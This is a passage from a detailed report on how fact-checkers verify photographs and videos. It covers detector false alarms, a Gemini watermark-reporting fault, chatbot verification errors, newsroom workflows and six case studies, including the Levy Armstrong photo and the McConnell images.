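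One product flagged six different photographs, so at least 40% of these genuine pictures got an "AI" verdict from at least one detector. A person who wants to discredit a real war photograph can run it through one detector after another until one flags it, then post only that result. A newsroom that receives a screenshot of a detector's verdict should therefore ask which other detectors the sender tried.

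Until it closed in January 2025, TrueMedia.org, the free site that supplied most of the material for *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, ran several detectors on each file and had human analysts review some of the results. Combining detectors produces extra false alarms, and a reviewer can remove them only with evidence that the detectors didn't have, such as the photographer's other shots. Review also takes time. At the investigator's 43 seconds per picture, just looking at 1,000 pictures would take about 12 hours.

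### A watermark checker that answered for the wrong file

Watermark readers should make far fewer mistakes than any of these products, but the software around them can still go wrong. In July 2026, *Warning*, an article by Schenk for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, described a serious fault in Google's Gemini chatbot. When Schenk and his colleagues were checking a video, Gemini first reported that it contained a SynthID watermark, but in later chats reported none.

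To find the cause, Schenk made files whose origin he knew. He had Gemini create a picture of a robot and animate it into a short video. He also photographed a fact-checker with a phone and recorded a short clip of the same person.

Next he opened four chats in Gemini. In each, he uploaded a file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, uploaded a second file and asked again.

| Chat | First file | Second file | Gemini's answer for the second file |
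|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone photograph | AI picture | No watermark (wrong) |
| 2 | AI picture | Phone photograph | Watermark (wrong) |
| 3 | AI video | Phone video | Watermark (wrong) |
| 4 | Phone video | AI video | No watermark (wrong) |

Each time, Gemini repeated its result for the first file. After every question, it briefly displayed a message that it was contacting a verification tool, so a user had good reason to think it had checked the new file. The same thing happened across media types. When Schenk uploaded an unmarked picture and then a marked video, Gemini reported no watermark in the video either. Several of his colleagues saw the same pattern with their own files.

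Four chats are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they are enough for this purpose because the answers followed a fixed pattern, other people could reproduce it, and it was known which files were AI-generated.

Because of the fault, Gemini repeated the first picture's watermark result for later pictures in the same chat, so its later answers gave no information about whether those pictures had watermarks. If 10% of the pictures a journalist checks have a watermark and the journalist uploads them in random order, a later picture has a 10% chance of having one whatever Gemini answers, and about 18% of the later answers would be wrong. A better watermark decoder would not have reduced that figure, because Gemini was reporting the decoder's result for another file.

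Schenk thought Gemini was mixing up the results somewhere between calling the detector and writing its answer, which fits everything he saw. He advised people to open a new chat for each file. On 16 July, a Google representative told Lead Stories that a fix had "rolled out globally", and Lead Stories' tests appeared to confirm this.

Any verdict that Gemini gave before the fix on the second or a later file in a chat is suspect, and published fact checks that relied on one are worth rechecking. Changing answers had been a warning sign for months. In January, The Intercept (2026) received contradictory verdicts from Gemini on one White House photograph, though the cause may have been different.

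### Five politicians' pictures

On 21 October, two weeks after Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public, Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

The true answers are less certain here than in Schenk's experiment because they depend on what the posters said. A politician has a reason to deny using AI, and a truthful person can be mistaken, since people often use AI without noticing. Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* lists iPhone features that use AI, including Portrait Mode and Night mode. A staff member might also have sharpened a picture in an app that adds the watermark. Full Fact sensibly calls the images "apparently real". Google's update suggests the company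 found something to correct, but it doesn't prove that all five flags were wrong.

Calculating a false-alarm rate from the five flags requires knowing how many genuine pictures people checked. In their test, Gowal and colleagues at Google set the rate for their partner version at 0.1%. At that rate, five false alarms would be normal after about 5,000 genuine pictures but very surprising after 200.

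An apparently wrong flag from a watermark checker can have several causes:

- Somebody really did edit the photograph with an AI tool that adds the watermark, so the reading is correct.
- The decoder has found a watermark in a file that never had one. This is a fault in the watermark test itself.
- The decoder is right, but the website or chatbot has returned the result for another file or misreported it. This was the fault in Gemini.
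- Somebody has planted a watermark in a genuine photograph to discredit it.

A checker can tell some of these causes apart with a few minutes' work. The checker can first submit the same file again in a new session, and then through another interface if there is one. The same decoder should give the same answer for the same file, so a different answer points to the surrounding software or to an update between the two checks. If the flag persists, the checker can ask the poster for the file as it came off the phone. If the detector finds a watermark in the posted copy but not in the original, an app or a person probably added it in between. If it also finds one in an untouched file from an ordinary camera, the decoder is probably at fault, and the checker should report this to Google.

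Schenk's test almost certainly shows a software fault. Full Fact's finding may be due to the decoder, the breadth of the label, or both. Neither case shows that SynthID is generally unreliable, but when a politician's reputation depends on a positive result, someone should repeat the check and ask for the original.

### What chatbots and search summaries tell people

Google's help page suggests asking Gemini whether Google AI created or edited a file, but it also suggests the much broader question "Is this a real video?" A watermark reader can answer the first question if the file has a watermark. The second also depends on where the video came from and what it shows, so Gemini has to search, judge by how the video looks or guess.

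In 2025, researchers writing for the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked seven AI models to confirm whether photographs were real and to identify where, when and by whom each was taken. The researchers knew the answers, and a fact-checker could have found them fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search. Only 14 of the 280 responses (5%) gave the correct location, date and photographer. The newest ChatGPT model did comparatively well, but no model was consistently right.

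Requiring all three details to be correct is a strict standard. If a model gave each detail correctly 37% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right in only 5% of its answers. The other 95% could still be partly correct, but a checker would have had to confirm nearly every answer, starting with the same reverse image search.

In November 2025, the news agency AFP reported that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in a chatbot style, had wrongly identified a picture of a Philippine politician as authentic. AFP's fact-checkers traced the picture to its creator, who had made it with Google's own AI. A chatbot has no record of the pictures that its company's generator has produced, so unless it runs the watermark reader, it has to assess them as it would any other picture.

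Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) tests the AI summaries that Google places above image search results. Full Fact took screenshots of key moments from misleading videos it had already checked and searched for them with Google Lens. The videos supposedly showed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, the conflict between India and Pakistan, the Air India crash of June 2025 and small boats arriving in the UK. For at least ten of the clips, the summary gave no indication that the footage wasn't what people claimed.

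Full Fact knew the true answers from its own earlier work, and the fact checks were already online when it ran the searches. This makes the summaries' failures worse than failures on a new video, because a reader who stops at the summary may miss a page further down that would have corrected it.

In August 2026, Full Fact reported on a longer trial that tested several chatbots on false claims as they circulated. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months. One test used an AI-generated picture that supposedly showed the cabin window of a Ryanair flight on which a passenger had nearly been sucked out. Most of the chatbots tested on it identified it as real. Chatbots also misidentified pictures and footage as coming from Iran or Israel.

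Some of the chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, but others still gave wrong ones. A chatbot's answer can therefore depend heavily on whether a person has already investigated the material.

### Why these errors fit with good benchmark scores

General multimodal models did better than specialised detectors in *WildAIGC-Bench* and on the images from X, but chatbots can still make such basic mistakes. The best model in *WildAIGC-Bench* missed 40% of the fakes, and its balanced accuracy was high mainly because it rarely called a press photograph fake. If a fact-checker asks five chatbots about 20 fake pictures and each chatbot recognises 60% of them, 40 of the 100 answers will be wrong.

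The models also tend to fail on the same pictures. Many of the fakes in *WildAIGC-Bench* went undetected by most of the tools, and the Ryanair window may be a picture of this kind. The majority answer from several chatbots would have been wrong about the Ryanair picture.

Lin and colleagues also found, in their test of political fakes, that a model can be good at ranking fakes as more suspect than real content and still miss many of them. On images, GPT-5 had an AUC of 96.6%, higher than any of the nine commercial products, but it missed 18% of the fakes. On videos, its AUC of 85.3% was the highest of any tool tested, but it missed 37% of the fakes. A chatbot user sees only the verdict, and so doesn't benefit from the good ranking.

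Audits and benchmarks also choose their cases differently. Full Fact picked claims that were misleading people and counted 39 errors. A benchmark measures the share of correct answers on a fixed set, about half of which is genuine pictures. An audit can show that a product gives dangerous answers about current news, and it can find faults that nobody thought to test for. Measuring how often the product fails would also require the number of questions and of correct answers.

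Another difference is that the benchmarks of AI-generated media test whether a tool can tell if a picture is fabricated, while several of Full Fact's examples, and all of CJR's, require identifying where a picture came from. A model could correctly judge that footage of an explosion is genuine and still name the wrong country.

Web search should help with questions about origin, and it raised every model's accuracy in *VeriTaS*. Researchers know whether they have given a model web search, but users of a chatbot or search summary often can't tell whether it searched, which pages it used or whether it processed the picture at all. The wording of a question can also change the verdict, as it did for one small model in *RA-Bench*. Someone who asks "Where in Iran was this filmed?" about a video filmed elsewhere has included the false claim in the question. Asking for links to earlier copies of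 the picture is safer, because the checker can open them and look at the dates.

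## How newsrooms combine tools with reporting

Newsroom guidance tends to put detectors late in a check, after the reporter has saved the post, looked for its source and worked out where and when somebody filmed it. Poynter (2026), a US journalism institute, gives roughly this order in its advice on investigating bystander video. It also quotes Henk van Ess, a trainer who builds verification tools, who estimates that 60% to 70% of visual forensics is human work.

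### The usual order of work

| Step | What software speeds up | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Save the post | Downloading the video and archiving the page | Notice that the post matters before it disappears |
| Find the earliest copy | Extracting frames and searching the web | Decide whether a result shows the same moment and has a reliable date |
| Contact the person who filmed | Finding the first account to post it | Win the person's trust, get the original file and test the story |
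| Fix the place and time | Suggesting locations and calculating sun angles | Match the buildings and shadows |
| Compare with other footage | Lining up soundtracks and finding movement in hours of video | Judge whether the clips show the same event and the same people |
| Run forensic tools | Scoring the file and reading watermarks | Work out what the tool reacted to |
| Record the reasoning | Logging each page visited | Explain why the evidence supports the conclusion |

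Newsrooms save the post first because the poster or the platform may remove it within an hour. Poynter advises downloading the video file rather than recording the screen.

Newsrooms next search for an earlier copy, because the search is quick and can end the check. If they find nothing older, the search may still lead them to the account that posted first, and from there to the person who filmed. That person may have the original file and the shots taken just before and after.

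Having the original video file can matter a great deal. After an explosion at Gaza City's Al-Ahli hospital on 17 October 2023, several newsrooms analysed the same footage and reached different conclusions. In CJR's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* (2026), Malachy Browne of the *New York Times* explains that copies can have altered frame rates, so someone without the original can miss a detonation. For example, converting a clip from 30 frames a second to 10 by keeping every third frame can remove a flash that appeared in only one or two frames.

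A reporter who runs a detector after other checks may have found a better copy of the image or video to test. Waiting also lets the reporter assess the other evidence first. In a 2024 experiment at the University of Mississippi, described in CJR's guide to deepfake detection, a detector's result sometimes changed how journalists saw their other checks, including ones they had already made. Running the detector last therefore reduces this influence but doesn't remove it.

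The order of the checks can vary. Reading a watermark takes seconds, so it is worth doing early. Someone with thousands of files may have to screen them with a classifier first, as the investigators' trial suggested.

### Lining up several cameras

Federal officers killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in separate shootings in Minneapolis, and bystanders filmed both. Journalists at the *Minnesota Star Tribune* lined up clips from different angles by matching the gunshot spikes in the audio. Their frame-by-frame analysis contradicted claims by members of the Trump administration about both killings.

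Suppose one soundtrack has gunshots at 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1 seconds and another has them at 7.0, 7.4 and 8.1. Shifting the second soundtrack five seconds earlier lines up all three shots, and the matching gaps are evidence that both cameras recorded the same event. Reporters still need to check the alignment against the pictures, because sound takes about 0.3 seconds to travel 100 metres, so a camera 100 metres farther from the gun records each shot roughly nine frames later at 30 frames a second.

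Software can also search far more material than a reporter could review. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, Browne describes using an AI model to compare satellite images of southern Gaza from before and after Israeli bombing. The model found more than 500 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs in areas Israel had told civilians were safe. A reporter then checked each one to rule out old craters and water towers.

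### How much a second detector adds

When a detector's result is doubtful, reporters often try another detector. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents. Five described cross-checking a tool's result, for example by running the file through several AI tools or looking for a better copy.

Agreement between detectors can add a lot of evidence or almost none. Suppose one in ten of the pictures a newsroom checks is fake, so the odds that a picture is fake are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a detector is ten times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine picture. If it flags a picture, the odds that the picture is fake rise to 10 to 9, or about even. If a second detector with the same error rates also flags it, and the two detectors' errors are independent, the odds rise to 100 to 9, or about 11 to 1.

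The general rule is

odds after both flags = odds before × (F₁/G₁) × (F₂/G₂)

where F₁ and G₁ are the shares of fakes and of genuine pictures that the first detector flags. F₂ and G₂ are the shares of *those flagged pictures* that the second detector flags too. If the errors are independent, F₂/G₂ is also ten. If the second detector always gives the same answer as the first, F₂/G₂ is one and its flag adds nothing.

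The table applies this to 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are fake. Each detector flags 60 of the fakes and 54 of the genuine pictures.

| Errors of the two detectors | Fakes that both flag | Genuine pictures that both flag | Odds that a picture with both flags is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | about 3 | 11 to 1 |
| Partly shared | 50 | 27 | about 2 to 1 |
| Identical | 60 | 54 | about 1 to 1 |

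Detectors trained on similar data are unlikely to fit the top row, because they may all react to the same kind of blur or compression. On *WildAIGC-Bench*, most of the tools missed the same fakes.

Suppose the two detectors share some errors, as in the middle row, and the reporter finds a clip that someone else filmed from across the street, showing the same people making the same movements. If such a clip is 20 times more likely to turn up when the picture is genuine than when it is fake, the odds go from about 2 to 1 in favour of a fake to about 11 to 1 against.

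The second clip adds so much because its possible errors have different causes from the detectors' errors. Compression may fool both detectors, but it doesn't affect whether another person filmed the event from across the street. The reporter still has to establish that the two clips come from different people, since one person could have generated both. A witness who has only watched the video online adds no independent evidence.

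The figure of 20 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much more likely genuine footage is than fake footage to have a second angle. Nothing in the interviews suggests that reporters do this arithmetic, but it gives them a reason to spend the next ten minutes looking for footage from another camera instead of running a third detector.

### What fact-checkers say about scores

The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how certain a tool was, but four didn't understand how tools calculated confidence scores or how to read them. One asked what the difference was between a score of 65 and a score of 74. Another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but that a tool that explained why it was only 70% sure would be very useful.

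*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) points out that people treat a detector's probability as a degree of trust, while researchers mostly report accuracy and seldom study calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the detector is right.

Several interviewees wanted tools to show the evidence behind a verdict, such as the frames where somebody's lips moved wrongly. Reporters can check those frames and show them to readers. Seven of the ten also considered it essential to know where a system came from and what data it was trained on. But explanations don't always help. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which written explanations helped laypeople recognise false information but didn't help journalists.

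Other studies have larger samples but cover broader questions. Cuartielles (2026) interviewed representatives of 20 fact-checking organisations in France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece, and found that they used AI mainly for gathering, monitoring and detection. In *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating*, Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén spoke to 17 professionals at four Nordic organisations, who found AI tools useful in some ways. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) reports interviews with 29 fact-checkers about Community Notes and AI-written notes.

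Interviews like these record only what people say they do, a limit Warren and colleagues acknowledge. Their interviews and those by Cuartielles date from mid-2024, before most of the generators now in use were released. None of this work compares fact-checkers' verdicts with known answers, so it can't show whether a newsroom that runs five tools is right more often than one that runs none.

*Fact-Checking* (Fengler, 2026), a report on a conference panel, describes research that compared interviews with the written guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations. The interviews largely matched the guidelines, especially on the need for human oversight. This is weak evidence of what fact-checkers do in practice, because both describe how the work is supposed to be done.

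In the Mississippi experiment, journalists sometimes relied too much on detectors, especially when the result matched their first instinct or their other checks had been inconclusive. This is better evidence than fact-checkers' statements in interviews that they are wary of detectors. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that he had been about 50% sure something was AI-generated and that a tool's score made him more confident. If the same feature, such as smooth skin, prompted both his suspicion and the score, he was counting the same evidence twice.

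### The detection equity gap

Some verifiers get much less from these tools than others do. The human-rights group WITNESS calls this the *detection equity gap*. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak (2026) define it as the difference between what detection tools can do technically and how useful they are where people need them most. They studied cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and interviewed fact-checkers and forensic experts.

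Part of the gap comes from training data. Experts who examined the data behind popular detectors found that it showed mostly white faces and that content showing other people was more likely to be labeled "fake". A detector may therefore produce more false alarms for a newsroom in Accra than for one in Oslo. Darker skin and heavy compression together made detection harder in a video of a Ghanaian politician. Language also matters for video with speech, because a detector may have been trained mainly on English and Spanish recordings.

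Poor-quality files make detection harder. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a clip of Israeli strikes in Tehran that reached experts as a recording of a monitor playing security-camera footage. Re-recording hides the traces that detectors use, and the many detectors built for faces are little help with footage of explosions.

Fact-checkers also have unequal access to tools. One couldn't use a voice-recognition tool because it required programming in Python, and tools that are free at first may start to cost money once enough people depend on them. Four of the ten fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study said cost limited which tools they could use. Three pointed out that when a check is done with free tools, readers can repeat it themselves.

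TRIED is also the name of WITNESS's checklist for detection tools, which covers performance on real files, clear results, access, fairness, regular updates and how well a tool fits with other verification methods. WITNESS calls it a benchmark, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The cases behind it show that the gap exists, but not how large it is. To measure the gap, researchers would have to run the same detectors on matched files that differed only in, say, language or skin colour.

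### A rapid-response service for suspected deepfakes

WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force since March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human-rights groups send it suspicious files, and media forensics specialists analyse them with their own tools and judgement. WITNESS then explains the results in terms non-specialists can use, including anything that may have made the analysis unreliable. In September 2026, WITNESS launched the force's first regional version, in Brazil, before the October elections.

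WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* (2025) reports that detection tools failed to give a reliable result in 36% of the cases. In 33%, the experts also used other methods, such as reading metadata or tracking related accounts. Audio recordings made up 64% of the cases, videos 31% and images only 5%, so the 36% figure is not a failure rate for ordinary pictures. WITNESS has said that the service takes some of the most difficult cases.

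One of the images showed a Ukrainian soldier, and posts online claimed he was making a Nazi salute. Detectors gave conflicting results. The analysts looked at related accounts and similar images, used other image-analysis tools and concluded that the photograph was authentic. It showed the soldier balancing on his prosthetic limbs.

About a third of submitted files are genuine but were wrongly called AI-generated, according to WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026). Before anyone analyses a submitted file, the chance that it is fake is therefore at most about two in three.

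Human review catches some tool errors before they reach a newsroom. A detector found signs of AI in a video that was evidence in a case against protesters in Georgia. Experts attributed the result to ordinary editing, because somebody had blurred parts of the video and drawn a red circle around an important area. But experts who didn't know the language of a recording had to rely on the tools alone. Some also relied on the tools alone for extremely graphic footage that they chose not to watch. The tools agreed about that footage, but their agreement is less reassuring if they tend to make the same errors.

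### Less time, money and footage

Faking an event can take less time than checking it. Van Ess writes in GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* that he invented a political scandal, complete with news anchors and protest footage, in 28 minutes for eight dollars. His guide describes a 30-second check, a five-minute check and a deep investigation. The two short checks can give a reporter a reason to hold a story, but they can't show that a picture is authentic. One of them advises further research when a tool puts the probability of forgery at 70% or higher, and a reporter could easily take 60% as permission to publish. The five-minute check also recommends TrueMedia.org, which is no longer running.

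Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, told CJR that after the Minneapolis shootings the group published findings as it verified them because it expected false statements from the US government. This gave other journalists evidence for their questions to the White House, but publishing in stages leaves colleagues less time to find mistakes.

A newsroom's budget limits the evidence it can get. Manisha Ganguly of the *Guardian* says open-source investigation once required little more than a laptop and a phone but now needs expensive software. Large newsrooms can buy the best satellite images, but small organisations often can't. Even a newsroom that can pay may not get the images if a company withholds them, as Planet Labs did when it stopped releasing daily pictures of the Middle East in April 2026.

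Investigators disagree about how much footage is available from Gaza. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* says there was far less from Gaza and Iran than from Syria or Ukraine, which left fewer chances to compare clips. Hadi Al Khatib, who founded the Syrian Archive, describes a great deal of published material from Gaza, along with heavy censorship and removal of posts. Both can be right, because a thousand clips from one small area may include only one of a particular strike. Other footage circulates in closed groups, and investigators need people's trust to see it.

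### Telling readers what the evidence supports

Fact-checkers in the research that Fengler describes found it difficult to explain a probability such as "60–70% AI-generated" to the public. Readers may also think the number means that about two-thirds of the picture is artificial, when it may represent something quite different.

Fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study considered it very important to show their work, linking to sources and giving enough detail for a reader to repeat the steps. Some organisations use one-word verdicts such as "false", which readers understand at once, while others write a sentence or more. For footage, a sentence is usually better, because "false" could mean that somebody generated the clip, edited it or gave a real one the wrong date.

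Careful reporters also publish only what the evidence supports. The *Star Tribune* team considered reporting that the officer who shot Good had left the scene. They recognised his haircut in several videos but lost sight of him for a few frames between clips, so they left the claim out.

When fact-checkers can't answer the main question, some drop the story. Three of the ten in Warren and colleagues' study had abandoned claims for lack of information, while others preferred to publish an "unverifiable" verdict. One argued that "the lack of information is also information", because it can show readers that a popular claim has little evidence behind it.

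One objection to reporting on unverified material is that the report still spreads it. In January 2024, a recording appeared to capture a school principal in Pikesville, near Baltimore, making racist and antisemitic remarks. Several local outlets said the clip was unverified, but many reporters interviewed parents about it, and the principal received death threats. An employee had made the recording with AI.

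"Could not verify" is most useful when a claim is already widespread and the newsroom states exactly what it checked. For example, the newsroom might write, "The buildings match Harbour Street, and we found no copy from before Tuesday. We could not reach the person who filmed the video or confirm the date." Readers who know who filmed the video or when it was filmed will then know what information to send.

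## Six verifications step by step

Fact-checkers usually publish their steps as well as their verdict. Six checks from 2023 to 2026 are detailed enough to show which step decided the verdict and how much the software contributed.

### An arrest photograph with added tears

On 22 January 2026, US authorities arrested the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong over a protest against immigration enforcement that had disrupted a church service in Saint Paul, Minnesota. The White House posted a picture on X that showed her crying, with her hands behind her back and someone wearing a badge behind her. The caption called her a "far-left agitator".

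The Associated Press compared this picture with one that the Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted at 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, 33 minutes before the White House. In Noem's version, Levy Armstrong has a neutral expression. One picture is almost certainly an altered copy of the other, rather than a separate photograph taken moments apart, because the badge and the lights shining through a curtain to the left of her head are in the same positions in both.

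The order of posting suggests which image is the original but doesn't prove it, because someone can post an edited copy first. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, said he was at the arrest and that she was calm and didn't cry. He wasn't a neutral witness, but the White House didn't dispute his account. Its deputy communications director answered the criticism with "The memes will continue." Fortune (2026) reported that Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day.

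The Intercept (2026) had also asked Google's Gemini chatbot to look for a SynthID watermark in the White House file, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Its journalists repeated the check after publishing their story, and *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* lists the three answers.

| Check | Gemini's verdict on the White House picture | Did Gemini cite SynthID? |
|---|---|---|
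| First, before publication | Google's AI had probably made or changed all or part of it | Yes |
| Second, a few hours after publication | An authentic photograph | No |
| Third, less than an hour later | Not made with Google's AI | Yes |

In the first check, Gemini gave the same verdict on the cropped copy and indicated that Noem's picture appeared to be the original. In the second, it described Levy Armstrong as "stoic", although the journalists had asked about the picture of her crying. Google said its staff couldn't reproduce the first result, and repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the first question, which the journalists hadn't saved. Google never explained the discrepancy. It's unclear from the answers alone whether the first check falsely detected a watermark or the third missed a real one.

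Noem's picture and the matching details settled the matter, and Kushner's account supported them. Gemini's first answer would also have identified the company whose software made the change, but its later answers made that uncertain. Someone who saw only the second answer might have reported that the tears were real.

### Earthquake pictures in five British news outlets

An earthquake of magnitude 6.0 struck eastern Afghanistan on 31 August 2025 and killed more than 800 people. Two pictures that soon appeared in the coverage showed ruined buildings under a moonlit sky with mountains behind. In one, small groups of people stood in the orange light of what looked like fires. MailOnline, the *Daily Express*, the *Mirror* and *The Sun* used both pictures and credited them to X. *The Times* used one without a credit.

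A credit to X shows where somebody found a picture, not who took it. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) describes an attempt to trace the photographer. The Afghan broadcaster Shamshad News had posted the pictures within hours of the earthquake, but Full Fact couldn't tell whether the broadcaster had obtained them from someone else. Full Fact asked, but had received no reply by the time it published. Media in several countries had used the pictures by then, possibly all from the same post.

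Full Fact then searched for the pictures with Google Lens and opened the "about this image" tab, which showed the label "made with Google AI" for both. Full Fact also showed them to Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who developed the JPEG ghost method. He confirmed that both contained a SynthID watermark and called this "highly compelling" evidence that somebody had edited or generated them with AI. After examining the watermark in more detail, he thought the pictures were most likely entirely AI-generated.

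Farid's opinion is useful, but he and Google Lens relied on the same watermark, so their findings aren't independent. In an earlier case involving a picture of the Los Angeles fires, Google had told Full Fact that it couldn't confirm how AI was used or to what extent. Full Fact therefore concluded that the Afghan pictures were "very likely" made with AI, but didn't rule out that parts of them showed real damage.

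That was enough to justify removing them, and all five outlets did so. The *Express*, however, still had one picture at the top of its live coverage when Full Fact published. The *Mirror* and the *Express* told readers that AI had probably created the pictures. MailOnline's note said the outlet had since learned they were AI-generated, which is more definite than Full Fact's finding. *The Times* and *The Sun* added no note.

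The watermark was nearly all the evidence in this case. Any of the five newsrooms could probably have found it in about a minute, and they already had a reason to look, because none of them could say who had taken the pictures. A newsroom in the same position today should still look for a second kind of evidence, because Full Fact later found that Google's public detector had flagged five apparently real photographs.

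### Senator McConnell in a hospital bed

Mitch McConnell, a US senator from Kentucky, went into hospital on 14 June 2026 and then largely disappeared from public view. On 7 July, the X account @BigPaleTone posted a picture that appeared to show him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. It spread on X and Reddit. The next day, the fact-checking site Snopes reported that the picture contained a SynthID watermark.

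The SynthID watermark doesn't identify which generator made the picture, because OpenAI had been adding SynthID to its own images since May. News sites treated the debunking as a success for Google, and a reader could easily have concluded that Google's generator had made the picture. TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* is typical.

In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, Payne (2026) uploaded the picture to OpenAI's checker for Lead Stories, and the checker identified it as an OpenAI image. The checker recognises only marks from OpenAI's own tools, so this result points to OpenAI and not Google. In a small test in eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), the checker likewise recognised an original ChatGPT picture but not pictures made with Gemini.

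Snopes and Lead Stories also seem to have examined the same picture. *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the Snopes check, links to the @BigPaleTone post that Payne used.

Payne's other checks were weaker. He pointed to tubes that merged without connecting to anything, waxy skin, distorted machines and a blurry hand. The tubes are good evidence, but compression can smooth skin and blur a hand in a real photograph. He also searched Google News and Yahoo News for "McConnell", "life support" and "hospital" and found no credible reports of the claim. But if the photograph were genuine and newly leaked, news outlets might not have reported on it yet.

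The watermark alone does not rule out that somebody edited a real hospital photograph. But the tubes, the machines and the hand all have faults, so the whole scene was more likely AI-generated.

The fact-checkers were also somewhat lucky that OpenAI's checker recognised the McConnell picture. TNW praises the watermark for surviving screenshots, but the checker failed to recognise a screenshot that eWeek's reporter took of a ChatGPT picture. If it had also failed on the McConnell picture, Payne would have had to rely on the visual signs and the news search.

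Four days after the Snopes check, McConnell's office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation centre, sitting beside his wife and holding a newspaper. Many people dismissed this one as fake too. Some said AI had made it, and others said it dated from a hospital stay in 2023, a claim that X's chatbot Grok repeated as fact.

In *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, McCullough (2026) checked both claims for PolitiFact. He found no copy of the photo from before 12 July, and neither Google's nor OpenAI's checker detected a watermark. Matthew Stamm, a forensics researcher at Drexel University, found no evidence of AI in the pixels, and Farid's team found none in the faces or lighting. These results fit a genuine photograph, but they also fit a good fake without a watermark.

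The newspaper was better evidence about the date. It matched the *Washington Post*'s sports page for 12 July 2026, which nobody could have photographed in 2023. A dated object in the scene sets the earliest possible date for a picture, while an older copy online sets the latest. The object is only good evidence if nobody edited it into the picture, so the forensic results still mattered.

People then shared a "close-up" of the newspaper with sharp but meaningless text as proof that the photograph was AI-generated. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, found that the close-up was itself AI-generated. Enlarging the photograph from McConnell's office only makes the blurry text larger. A suspicious detail from a picture is therefore worth checking against the earliest available copy.

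### A real press call with unreadable signs

On 29 April 2026, Scotland's first minister, John Swinney, posted a picture of himself with supporters of his Scottish National Party (SNP). They stood below a digital billboard with the slogan "The SNP wants to lower your bills." The billboard was readable, but the writing on some handheld signs was distorted. Some faces were blurred and a few bodies seemed to merge. At least two dozen social media users questioned whether the picture was real or AI-generated.

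Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* compares the image with news agency photographs from an SNP press call in Edinburgh that day, and with one posted by a party communications officer. These photographs show a very similar scene, but with readable signs and a noticeably darker billboard. The agency photographs are the more valuable comparison because their photographers don't work for the party.

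Full Fact asked the SNP whether it had used AI. The party didn't answer directly, but said it had edited the picture quickly because bright sunlight had obscured the billboard, and that the people pictured were "100% real".

The photographs confirm that the event took place and that somebody later edited Swinney's picture. The party's explanation accounts for the brighter billboard but not for the signs, because ordinary brightening doesn't turn clear letters into nonsense. An AI editing tool that redraws parts of a picture can, so that is the most likely cause. Full Fact didn't establish which program the party had used.

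Full Fact's article doesn't mention any detector, and one probably wouldn't have helped much. People might have taken a verdict of "AI" to mean that nobody had attended the press call, or "real" to mean that nobody had changed the picture.

A watermark can cause the same confusion. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) covers a December photograph of a US congressman watching football on television with his father. It contained an AI watermark because somebody had altered parts of it to protect the family's privacy. The watermark reading was correct, but the scene was real, as in Edinburgh. In both cases, a version without the edit was more informative than any further analysis of the edited one.

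### A burned body and a free detector

Within days of Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, the official accounts of Israel and its prime minister's office posted a photograph of a charred body, which they described as a baby killed by Hamas. After the commentator Ben Shapiro shared it, an influencer with more than half a million followers posted a screenshot showing that the free detector AI or Not had labelled the picture AI-generated. One post containing such a screenshot had more than 21 million views before it came down, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023).

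The technology site 404 Media repeated the test and asked Farid to examine the picture. Atienza (2023), in *Post Falsely Claim Image Of Burned Israeli Child Are AI Generated*, ran other tools for the site Check Your Fact.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| AI or Not, repeated by 404 Media | AI-generated |
| AI or Not on a photograph of the same body from another angle | Real |
| Four other detectors tried by 404 Media | Not AI-generated |
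| Hive and a detector on the site Hugging Face, tried by Check Your Fact | Not AI-generated |
| The WeVerify plugin, used by Check Your Fact | No sign of alteration |
| Farid's own detectors | Real |
| Farid's examination of shapes and shadows | No sign of AI |

Farid noted that a table leg and its screw were perfectly formed, whereas generators at the time had trouble with straight lines and regular shapes. The shadows of a man's fingers and a white sheet were also consistent with a light from above. This reasoning was sound in 2023 but would be less convincing now.

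The photograph from another angle is a different kind of useful evidence, because a forger would have had to produce two consistent pictures of the same body. But the Israeli government posted both, so they aren't independent sources.

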